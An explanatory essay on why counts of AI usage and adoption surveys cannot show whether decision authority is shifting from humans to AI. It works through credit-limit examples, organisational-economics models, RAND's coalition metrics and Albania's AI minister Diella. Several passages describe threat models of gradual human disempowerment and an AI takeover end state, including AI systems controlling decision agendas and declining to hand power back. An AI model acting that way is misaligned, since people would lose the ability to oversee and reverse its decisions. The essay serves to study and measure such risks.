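# Why counts of AI usage do not measure shifts in decision authority

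## What counts of AI usage record

Most figures on the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) come from AI companies' tallies of what people ask their systems to do and from surveys of whether people or firms use AI. Economists and officials use these figures to track how fast AI is spreading and which kinds of work it is used for. People also cite them in a different debate, about whether humans are losing control over the decisions that firms, governments and other institutions make.

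Usage counts are poorly suited to showing whether decision authority has shifted. Decision authority is the ability to settle a matter, even against someone else's recommendation, whether through formal right or practical control. A manager who consults an AI system may keep all of this authority or give most of it up, and the log of the consultation can look the same in either case.

A usage count is any tally of recorded AI use, such as the number of conversations, users, or firms that say they use AI. A task share is the fraction of recorded AI interactions that involve a given kind of task. An adoption rate is the fraction of people or firms that report using AI at all.

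### From a conversation to a task share

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes task shares in its Economic Index. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations from November 2025 on Claude.ai, which mostly serves consumers, and over the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

In a hypothetical case, the credit manager of a building-supplies wholesaler pastes a customer's accounts into Claude and asks whether to raise the customer's credit limit from $20,000 to $50,000. Claude points to some slow payments in the spring and recommends $35,000. The manager types "thanks" and closes the window.

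Suppose the credit manager's conversation is included in the sample. Anthropic uses Claude to classify every anonymised transcript by the same attributes, including whether its purpose was work, coursework or private life, how much schooling a person would need to follow the request, whether Claude succeeded, and how much autonomy the user allowed it. The conversation also gets a task label from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. For the credit manager, the label might be something like "assess a customer's finances to decide on credit". A task's share is the percentage of sampled conversations that carry its label, so 2,000 conversations out of a million give a share of 0.2%.

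The results describe fairly well what people use Claude for. Anthropic found about 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai. The ten most common made up 24% of the sample, up from 21% in January 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations on Claude.ai and nearly half of API traffic.

The denominator, though, is conversations with Claude, not credit decisions. If many programmers moved to a rival product, the task share for credit assessment would rise even if credit managers used Claude no more than before. The word "decide" in a task label describes what the occupation involves and is not evidence that Claude made the decision.

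Task coverage, a related figure, is the share of an occupation's O\*NET tasks that appear in the Claude data. In the first Index, Anthropic found that about 36% of occupations saw AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. By the January 2026 edition the figure was 49%, but this later figure pools data from all editions, so a task that appeared once presumably stays in the tally even if nobody brings it to Claude again. Anthropic has since adjusted coverage for how often Claude succeeds and how much of a worker's time each task takes, which raises coverage for data entry keyers and radiologists and lowers it for teachers and software developers. Adjusted coverage is a better guide to which jobs AI could affect, but it still depends on what the transcripts contain, and Anthropic concedes that it is "not always clear how these conversations might map onto changes in the real world". The data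 do not include the wholesaler's ledger, which would show whether a new credit limit was entered.

### From a questionnaire to an adoption rate

The most closely watched American adoption rate comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which goes out every two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each firm answers every twelve weeks. Firms answer "yes", "no" or "do not know" to whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The adoption rate is the estimated share that answers "yes", with "do not know" answers included in the denominator.

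Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly affect the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could truthfully answer no. It then broadened the question to AI "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured rate had risen gradually to about 10% under the old question and jumped to 17% under the new one, with no matching surge in actual use.

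The rate then rose under the broader question. The U.S. Census Bureau's review, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), gives a range of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the Bureau's series by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% for the two weeks to July 26, 2026, and 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026. That is a rise of about seven percentage points in under eleven months with the same wording, and there is no good reason to dismiss it.

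The wording has since changed again. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Since the collection that began on October 19, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. Willison shows that it also replaced the examples, including machine learning and voice recognition, with phrases such as "virtual SI agents for customer service". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that in the first round under the new name, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. In the next round, which covered the two weeks to November 1, the "yes" share was 25.0%, the latest figure in Kent Applied's copy.

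About a quarter of American firms with employees say they use AI, but the figure would be quite different with another unit. The Census count gives a four-person design studio the same weight as a bank, and small firms vastly outnumber large ones. In Willison's averages over six survey rounds up to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper on the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares that 18% with two other surveys from late 2025. In one, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. In the other, answers from senior leaders imply that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI.

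According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, while fewer than a quarter told the Census Bureau that month that they used any. Much of the gap is presumably due to which businesses' payments were counted, since the payment data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company.

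None of these rates measures how much a firm uses AI or what it uses AI for. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

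The Census Bureau asks for more detail in a supplement to its survey. Firms mark which of 15 business functions used AI, including strategy, human resources, and legal and compliance. They also mark whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented an employee's task or introduced a new one. If AI performed tasks that employees used to do, firms mark whether the number of those tasks was small, moderate or large. They can also report that they developed new workflows. The Bureau's definition of AI includes "decision making systems", but no item covers who approves such a system's output, or whether anybody does. A lender whose software turns down applicants without human review and a lender whose receptionist dictates emails to a voice-recognition program would both tick "yes" to using AI.

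### Gradual disempowerment and what its authors wanted measured

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that these systems serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on its citizens, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. As AI replaces people in more roles, both this dependence and deliberate steering weaken. Competition adds to the pressure, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that does not. A loss of influence in one system also spreads to the others, for instance when companies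 turn economic power into political power. The paper warns that the loss of human influence could eventually become effectively irreversible, which it counts as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measurements to detect whether such a shift is under way. For the economy, they suggested tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without human supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. For politics, they suggested tracking AI's role in legal processes, policy formation and the security services, the complexity of legislation (as a rough proxy for whether humans can still understand it), and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The cultural measures include the proportion of widely consumed content that AI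 produces and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems.

Usage data could help with some of the cultural items, since measuring how many people keep up a relationship with a chatbot is partly a matter of counting users. It helps very little with the corporate items. Computing the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI would require a list of decisions, a rule for which of them are major, and a way to tell who or what made each one. Task shares are calculated from conversations and adoption rates from firms, so neither can be rescaled into a fraction of decisions.

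Kulveit and colleagues also left open a harder problem, which they list among their research priorities: how to tell beneficial augmentation of human abilities from a problematic displacement of human influence. The Economic Index has a similarly named category, but it describes the form of the exchange and does not measure this difference. Anthropic classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work together, and 45% as automation, in which Claude carries out the task directly. The credit manager could work with Claude for an hour and then adopt its figure without thinking about it, or could ask for a complete recommendation in a single request and then reject it.

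In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) noted that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They proposed some of their own, based on a model of coalitions.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, opens with the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and offers metrics that "indicate the influence of AIs over important societal functions". How well they do this depends on whether they track AI's influence or only its presence. Usage data are easily taken as a measure of influence. For example, *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an online directory page, calls for comprehensive methods "to detect and quantify human disempowerment" and lists two resources, one of which is the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic makes a more modest claim for the Index,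 offering it as a leading indicator of AI's economic impact.

### What is missing from the record

A usage record, whether a labelled conversation or a ticked box, would need at least four more pieces of information before it could be evidence of who decides.

- The decision at stake. The task label shows that a user discussed a customer's credit. It does not show the $50,000 request, or whether there was a live request at all (the user might have been a trainee working through an old file). A "yes" in the Census survey does not point to any particular decision.

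- The person entitled to make it. Perhaps the credit manager may set limits up to $25,000 alone and needs the finance director's signature above that. Claude's recommendation of $35,000 would then be advice to somebody who could only pass it on.

- What anybody did with the output. The limit may have gone to $35,000, or to the full $50,000, or stayed where it was because the customer withdrew the request that afternoon. Claude can rate the conversation a success in every one of these cases, because the rating depends on the transcript and the transcript stops at "thanks".

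- What the manager would have decided without it. If she had $35,000 in mind before she opened the chat, Claude's answer changed nothing about the limit. If she had meant to refuse, it changed a good deal. The wholesaler's own books cannot settle this one, since the ledger shows $35,000 either way.

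## What it means to hold decision authority

Suppose a credit manager at a building-supplies wholesaler needs the finance director's signature for credit limits above $25,000. A customer asks for $50,000, and Claude recommends $35,000. The manager forwards that figure to the director, who signs it, and a clerk enters it in the ledger. The owners will lose money if the customer fails to pay. On paper, only the director has decision authority over the request, because only he could set a different limit whatever the others thought.

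Doing most of the work behind a decision does not confer the authority to make it. Claude may have done nine tenths of the reading and arithmetic and still have gained no authority to set the limit. The work does involve small choices, such as which late payments to mention, and these can sway the outcome, but the director can still refuse.

The difference between advice and authority shows when people disagree. If the director accepts every recommendation the manager makes, she may control the firm's credit limits completely or not at all, depending on whether he would also accept a recommendation he disliked. A long run of agreement does not show whether he would.

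People can bear the consequences of decisions they did not make. A lender's owners bear the loss on a bad loan although they never saw the loan file, and a compliance officer may have to answer for software she has no power to switch off. Conversely, a lender can set up software to reject applicants with no human involved, although nobody can fire the software or take it to court.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

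*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Often one party holds formal authority while another holds real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

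In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects. At first neither knows which projects are good, and at least one would be very bad for the superior and at least one for the subordinate. Both can put effort into finding out. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate learns, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it.

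She accepts even though she knows he is looking after his own interests. If she chose blindly, she might pick the costly project, whereas his favourite benefits her on average as long as their interests overlap at all. She can overrule him at any time, but she lacks the information to use that right well. Aghion and Tirole say that the subordinate in this situation has real authority.

Let P be the chance that the superior informs herself and A the chance that the subordinate does. Let B be her payoff from her own favourite project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both prefer the same project. Before subtracting anything for effort, her expected payoff is P·B + (1 − P)·A·α·B. The subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − P)·A.

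Suppose the finance director looks properly into 20% of the requests that reach him, the credit manager looks into 90%, and the two would agree on 80% if both had looked. The director decides 20% of requests himself, and the manager's recommendation settles 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough, so the limit stays the same. The director overrules the manager in only 3.6% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2). In 14.4%, he signs something he would have rejected if he had read the file.

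A more diligent director could overrule the manager at almost the same rate. If he looked into 90% of requests and agreed with her on 96%, he would overrule her in 3.2% of cases. Her recommendation would settle only 9% of requests, and he would sign something he would have rejected in fewer than one case in 200. So a low rate of overruling does not by itself show who has real authority.

In the model, a superior may also have good reason to stop studying requests. The gain from studying a request, compared with relying on the subordinate, is (1 − A·α)·B. With the first set of numbers, the director gains 28% of B on each request he studies. With an adviser that studied every file and picked his preferred limit 95% of the time, he would gain only 5% of B, and a busy director would reasonably spend the time on something else. Better advice therefore tends to move real authority towards the adviser,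 even if the rules on who signs stay the same.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that have this effect, including overload, urgent decisions and having several superiors who share the power to intervene. They point out that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Someone who receives an AI-written recommendation ten minutes before a deadline is in a similar position.

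Part of the theory fits AI systems less well. For Aghion and Tirole, a main reason to give up formal authority is to motivate the subordinate, who works harder on proposals if nobody can overrule him. An AI system doesn't need this motivation, which leaves reasons such as speed and cost for giving it the right to decide. The subordinate in the model also has his own preferences, whereas an AI system may only apply thresholds that a software supplier chose. In that case, it may be more accurate to say that the supplier holds the real authority.

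There is little evidence on how workplaces divide decision authority between people and AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and work design and found only 14 with direct evidence on this question, compared with 87 on psychosocial outcomes such as wellbeing. The paper borrows the terms "formal authority" and "real authority" from Aghion and Tirole but links an AI's superior information to formal authority. In the original theory, better information gives the subordinate real authority, while formal authority stays where the contract or law put it.

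### Four steps of a decision

It is often misleading to ask who made a decision as if it happened in one moment. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the process into four steps:

- Initiation is the making of proposals. The credit manager, with Claude's help, proposes $35,000.

- Ratification is the choice of which proposals to carry out. The finance director signs.

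- Implementation is carrying them out. The clerk enters the new limit and the warehouse ships on credit.

- Monitoring is measuring how well the people who make decisions perform, and rewarding them accordingly. At the end of the year somebody compares the manager's limits with the bad debts and sets her bonus.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They treat bearing financial risk as a third, separate function. They hypothesise that when the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, as in large corporations and nonprofits, the organisations that survive give control of those decisions to other people. In a small family firm, the same few people can manage decisions, control them and bear the risk, because any cheating would mostly harm themselves.

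An AI system bears none of the wholesaler's losses, so by Fama and Jensen's reasoning, a firm that lets AI propose and carry out decisions has a strong reason to have others ratify and monitor them. This extends their argument, which was about people and contracts, and they did not test it.

A usage log records initiation best, because people draft and compare proposals in a chat window. It can also record implementation if the AI system itself enters the new limit in other software. Ratification mostly happens elsewhere, in a signature or at a meeting. Some AI tools ask for the user's approval before acting, and the log may keep that click, but it does not show whether the user had the right to approve a $35,000 limit. Monitoring usually comes months later. If the manager asks Claude to review last year's bad debts, the log will contain another conversation about credit, with nothing connecting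 it to the earlier one.

Whoever ratifies a decision normally has the final say, so ratification is the step that matters most for decision authority, but it is also one of the steps that usage data cover worst. The coverage is even worse when software combines several steps. A lender's program can score an applicant, reject her and send the letter within a second. The ratification happened when somebody at the lender approved the program's cut-off score, perhaps two years earlier.

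### Why a share of the votes is not a share of power

Political scientists faced a similar measurement problem in voting bodies long before AI. In 1958, the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, had six member states. In its Council of ministers, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission, the EEC's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass by qualified majority.

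Luxembourg had 5.9% of the votes in these ballots but no power to change the result. Its vote could matter only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. This was impossible because each of those states had two or four votes, so their total was always even.

One way to measure power is to go through every possible combination of yes votes and count how often each member could change the result by switching sides. A member's share of all these swings is its Banzhaf index. France's index is 23.8%, close to its 23.5% of the votes. Belgium's is 14.3%, somewhat higher than its 11.8% of the votes. Luxembourg's is zero because switching its vote could never change the result.

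The voting rule matters as much as the voting weights. When the Council voted by qualified majority without a Commission proposal, the treaty also required at least four states to vote in favour. Luxembourg, with its single vote, could then decide the outcome by joining the three large states as the fourth.

Figures on how often AI participates in decisions do not measure its authority over them. An AI system that contributes to 60% of a bank's loan files could have almost no power over the bank's lending or almost total power, depending on how the bank uses those files to decide on loans.

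### RAND's coalition model

In their work at RAND, Moon and Boudreaux build their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its central notion is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever all its members want the same thing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. In the 1958 Council, France, West Germany and Italy formed a minimal coalition, as did any two of them together with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg belonged to no minimal coalition.

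Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal coalitions, and the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many members are human. They intend these for many kinds of decision-making, so that researchers can compare domains and notice if a change is speeding up.

They also describe three pathways by which AI could reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, which changes the make-up of the decisive groups. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

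Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla form an investment committee that decides by majority, and an AI system drafts every paper they discuss. A usage count would record AI use in 100% of the committee's decisions. But any two of the three people can carry a motion, so the minimal coalitions are the three pairs, and the AI is in none of them. If the committee gives the AI a vote and requires three votes out of four, the AI is in three of the four minimal coalitions. If the AI instead takes Carla's seat and the committee keeps its majority rule, the AI is in two of the three.

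| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | With the AI as a member | Fewest humans who can carry a motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans, majority rule, AI drafts | Ana + Ben, Ana + Carla, Ben + Carla | 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 |
| AI gains a vote, three of four needed | Ana + Ben + Carla, Ana + Ben + AI, Ana + Carla + AI, Ben + Carla + AI | 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| AI replaces Carla, two of three needed | Ana + Ben, Ana + AI, Ben + AI | 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

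The AI drafts every paper in every arrangement, so a count of AI-drafted papers would stay at 100%. Coalition size alone would also mislead, because it is two in both the first and third arrangements, even though in the third Ana can carry a motion against Ben with only the AI's support. In the second arrangement, every motion still needs the support of two humans, but two humans can no longer pass one by themselves, and the AI can join the third human to block them.

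In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An absolute monarch would also meet this condition, as would a committee of three people who must agree unanimously, so it indicates AI control only together with the composition metric. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes the end state as one in which AI systems are in control, and gives reasons why people might not be able to reverse it. The AI systems would have to decide to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions at once would be costly.

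The model's weak point is a voter who always follows advice, at least if one derives the coalitions from the written rules. If Carla, in the first arrangement, always votes for whatever the AI's paper recommends, the AI still belongs to no minimal coalition under the rules. In practice, though, the committee now works like the third arrangement, with the AI in Carla's seat. If Ben starts doing the same, the AI's recommendation always wins. The AI then forms a minimal coalition of one, which is the model's end state, even though the written rules give it no vote.

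Researchers could instead apply the metrics to effective coalitions, and Boudreaux speaks in the interview of AIs that "effectively become members of the deciding groups". They would then have to measure separately how people vote when they disagree with the AI. Carla has also kept her formal authority and could change her mind tomorrow, whereas a colleague who lost her seat to the AI could not get it back so easily. Treating the two women as equally powerless would ignore this difference.

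A list of winning coalitions drawn up from the voting rule also misses agenda control. If the AI leaves a good investment out of the committee's papers, the committee will never vote on it, but the list stays the same. Moon and Boudreaux recognise this pathway, but detecting it would mean examining the options as well as the votes.

In the interview, Boudreaux also mentions more everyday signs: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. He gives more weight to trends than to any single handover, since each handover may be reasonable on its own. This is sensible, but the example of the two finance directors shows that the override rate could fall because the adviser agrees with the director more often or because the director has stopped reading.

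Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop agency evaluations to test whether an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. They also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. For instance, a rule that every motion needs two humans would allow the committee's second arrangement and forbid the third. Moon and Boudreaux further recommend that organisations and governments track the composition of coalitions over time and assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which depends on keeping the necessary expertise. According to RAND, work is under way on "agency audits" that would let governments and companies check how a new AI model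 might affect human decision-making.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reported his promise that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". If that had happened, it would have been a very clear transfer of decision authority to an AI system.

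The government launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes a government page listing 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital stamp. These figures come from its work helping people use public services, so they are not evidence that it awarded any contracts.

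The legal position of Albania's AI minister was doubtful from the start. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the law firm Akin, notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and that observers therefore saw the appointment as symbolic. The presidential decrees on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution.

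The court rejected their request on October 8, 2026 and published its reasons on November 9. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet or a constitutional official. It described Diella as an AI platform for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It added that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies and officials. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court also said that the body or official who holds the legal power remains responsible for anything an institution does through AI.

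This was a narrow victory for Rama. The court held that the decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules, so it could not review them in the way the opposition wanted. It also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The appointment remains in force, as Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) notes, but on the court's reading it carries no powers.

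The formal authority to award a contract still belongs to people and public bodies. There is less evidence about who actually signs contracts. The official gazette, Fletorja Zyrtare (2026), lists an order of January 7, 2026 in which the finance minister delegated powers of the head of the contracting authority, the public body that does the buying. This suggests officials were still delegating signing powers to one another four months after Diella's appointment, though it is only indirect evidence about who signed any particular contract. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government will not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

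There is some doubt about how much procurement work Diella does. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister set a goal of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. By mid-November 2026, Rama had announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to early claims about the plan, the process will not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually.

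The ruling does not settle who will actually decide once these systems are in use. If Diella ranks the bids and an overloaded official signs for the top one without opening the rest, the official will have little more than formal authority. Some of the control could pass to whoever sets the ranking criteria. This is a practical concern in Albania. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that authorities are investigating the agency that developed Diella over alleged bid-rigging. The manual checks that Rama has promised could provide some evidence of who actually decides, if losing bidders use them and the state publishes how often a complaint changes the winner.

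## The inference from more usage to less human authority

If Diella ranked the bids in every Albanian public tender next year, AI use in procurement would stand at 100%. Many people would conclude that officials no longer decide who gets the state's contracts. They might be right, but the figure alone would not show it. The conclusion rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Recorded use of AI has risen.
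2. The recorded uses bear on decisions.
3. The AI's output settles those decisions, even where people would have chosen otherwise.
4. Humans no longer control what the output settles.
5. Losing that control is disempowerment.

A usage count can show that recorded use has risen, provided the question and the population stay the same. The Census Bureau kept both the same for most of a year, so the rise in its adoption rate over that period is good evidence that more American firms use AI. A usage count does not show that any of the other premises are true.

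To show that uses of AI bear on decisions, researchers have to link them to specific decisions, for instance through a reference number that appears in both a chat and a credit file. A task label only raises the probability that such a link exists.

Testing the third premise requires knowing what the person would have chosen without the AI and what they chose in the end, for the same decision. An employer could ask staff to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. It could also withhold the AI's output in a random selection of cases and compare the results with the rest.

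Whether humans still control the outcome depends on whether they could, for example, refuse the output, reverse the decision later or stop using the system without too much difficulty. A claim that humans "no longer" have control also needs evidence that they had it before. If the building-supplies wholesaler used to copy every credit limit from a credit agency's report, then Claude has replaced the agency, and the credit manager has lost no control.

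Job titles and signing rules are weak evidence of who actually makes decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, notes that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. Development researchers face a similar problem when they study households, and they often ask people directly. *Concepts and Measures of Agency Empowerment and Related Issues* (2022) describes surveys in which people report who decides on major purchases, healthcare or visits to relatives: themselves, their partner, both together or someone else. How often a couple talk about money would not show which of them decides how to spend it.

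The last premise needs a value judgement as well as evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that people can depend on AI without being disempowered, and that any assessment of disempowerment involves a view about which forms of influence matter. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. On that view, a credit manager who leaves routine credit limits to Claude and uses the time saved to win new customers may have gained power.

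A gap in the argument does not make its conclusion false. Humans could be losing authority quickly while usage counts barely moved.

### How many decisions AI changes

The third premise is a matter of degree, and some simple arithmetic shows how much a usage count leaves open. Let usage be the share of an organisation's decisions in which somebody consults AI. The disagreement rate is the share of those decisions in which the person's own judgement would have differed from the AI's output. The reliance rate is the share of those disagreements that the person decides as the AI's output says. Then:

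share of decisions changed by AI = usage × disagreement rate × reliance rate

The AI does not change a decision if nobody consults it, if the person would have reached the same answer anyway, or if the person disagrees with its answer and does not follow it.

If usage is 80%, but we don't know how often staff disagree with the AI or how often they then follow it anyway, the AI may have changed anywhere from 0% to 80% of decisions. The figure would reach 80% only if staff disagreed with the AI every time they used it and always followed it anyway. That is very unlikely, but the usage figure alone does not rule it out.

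Knowing how often staff disagree with the AI can narrow the range a lot. If they disagree in only 5% of the decisions where they consult it, the AI cannot have changed more than 4% of all decisions, whatever the reliance rate.

An override log, which records decisions that depart from the AI's output, is much less useful. If staff override the AI in 10% of the decisions where they consult it, they must have disagreed with it at least that often. They may also have disagreed but followed its output in any of the other 90%. If they consult the AI in 80% of decisions, it could therefore have changed anywhere from 0% to 72% of all decisions.

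The table applies the formula to three hypothetical offices that handle insurance claims.

| Office | Usage | Disagreement rate | Reliance rate | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.8% |
| South | 30% | 40% | 90% | 10.8% |
| East, two years ago | 20% | 30% | 80% | 4.8% |
| East, today | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3.0% |

Out of every 1,000 claims, staff in the North office consult AI on 800, disagree with it on 40 and follow it against their own judgement on 8 of those 40. Staff in the South office consult it on 300, disagree with it on 120 and follow it against their own judgement on 108 of those 120. A ranking by usage would put the North office well ahead, although AI changes more than 13 times as many decisions in the South office. This could easily happen if the North office used AI to double-check simple claims, while inexperienced staff in the South office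 used it on disputed ones.

In the East office, usage tripled while the share of decisions changed by AI fell by more than a third. A better AI model might explain why staff disagree with it less often, and a few embarrassing errors might explain why they are less willing to give in when they do disagree. Someone who saw only the usage figures would probably conclude that the office was handing its decisions over to AI.

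### Assumptions behind the formula

The most important assumption is that the person would have formed a judgement of their own. Often they would not have.

Suppose an AI system does the credit manager's part of the work for the finance director who reads only one credit file in five. He would disagree with the AI on 18% of requests if he read the files. He signs four fifths of those without reading them, so his reliance rate is 80% and the AI changes the decision on 14.4% of all requests.

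But without the AI, this director would not have read those files either, and the limits would have stayed as they were. Compared with that outcome, the AI may have changed as many as 72% of decisions, the share that its recommendations settled. The 14.4% figure instead compares his decisions with those he would have made if he had read the files. Anyone who reports a share of decisions changed by AI should say which comparison they made.

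Some systems have no sensible human judgement to compare with. A bank's fraud filter may clear millions of card payments a day, far more than its staff could review. The disagreement rate then has no clear meaning, even though the software decides nearly every case.

A person's judgement can also become more like the AI's. After two years of working with Claude, the credit manager may assess customers much as Claude does. The disagreement rate would then fall, so the formula would show Claude changing fewer decisions even though its influence on her had grown.

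A comparison with the person as they were at the start avoids this problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this in a mathematical model of a person who receives messages from an AI adviser. Its disempowerment index is the value the person could have attained with no adviser, minus the value expected when they respond to the adviser's messages as best they can. Both values are defined by the goals the person had at the outset. The paper leaves the case in which the adviser changes those goals for future work.

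Because the index measures value, an adviser that improves a person's results gets credit. The formula instead counts changed decisions, so correcting a plain arithmetic mistake and giving ruinous advice each count as one. However, the index would be very hard to estimate in a real office, because someone would have to work out how well each person would have done alone.

The formula also gives every decision the same weight, whatever its stakes. If the 8 changed claims in the North office were worth $500,000 each and the 108 in the South office $1,000 each, AI would have changed the outcome on $4 million of claims in the North and $108,000 in the South. Ranking the offices by dollar value would then reverse their order. Stakes can differ even more when one decision governs many others, as when a lender approves the cut-off score that its software will apply to every applicant.

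A low share of changed decisions does not prove that people hold the authority, since the AI's advice may match their own views. The reliance rate comes closer to measuring decision authority because it covers only the cases in which the two differ. The finance director who seldom reads the files has a reliance rate of 80%, and his more diligent counterpart has a rate of 10%, although they overrule their adviser almost equally often.

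Compromises do not fit the formula well. If the credit manager has $50,000 in mind, Claude recommends $35,000, and she settles on $40,000, she has neither followed Claude nor ignored it. For amounts of money, a better measure would be how far the final figure moved towards the AI's.

All three rates must come from the same pool of decisions. Suppose an insurer consults AI on every decision, and half of its decisions are about prices and half about claims. On prices, staff disagree with the AI 40% of the time and give in in 10% of those cases. On claims, they disagree 10% of the time and give in in 90% of those cases. The AI therefore changes 6.5% of the insurer's decisions. Multiplying the average disagreement rate (25%) by the average rate of giving in (50%) would produce 12.5%, nearly twice the true figure. Combining a national adoption rate with a reliance rate from a laboratory experiment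 could produce a much larger error.

### When everyone uses AI to write code

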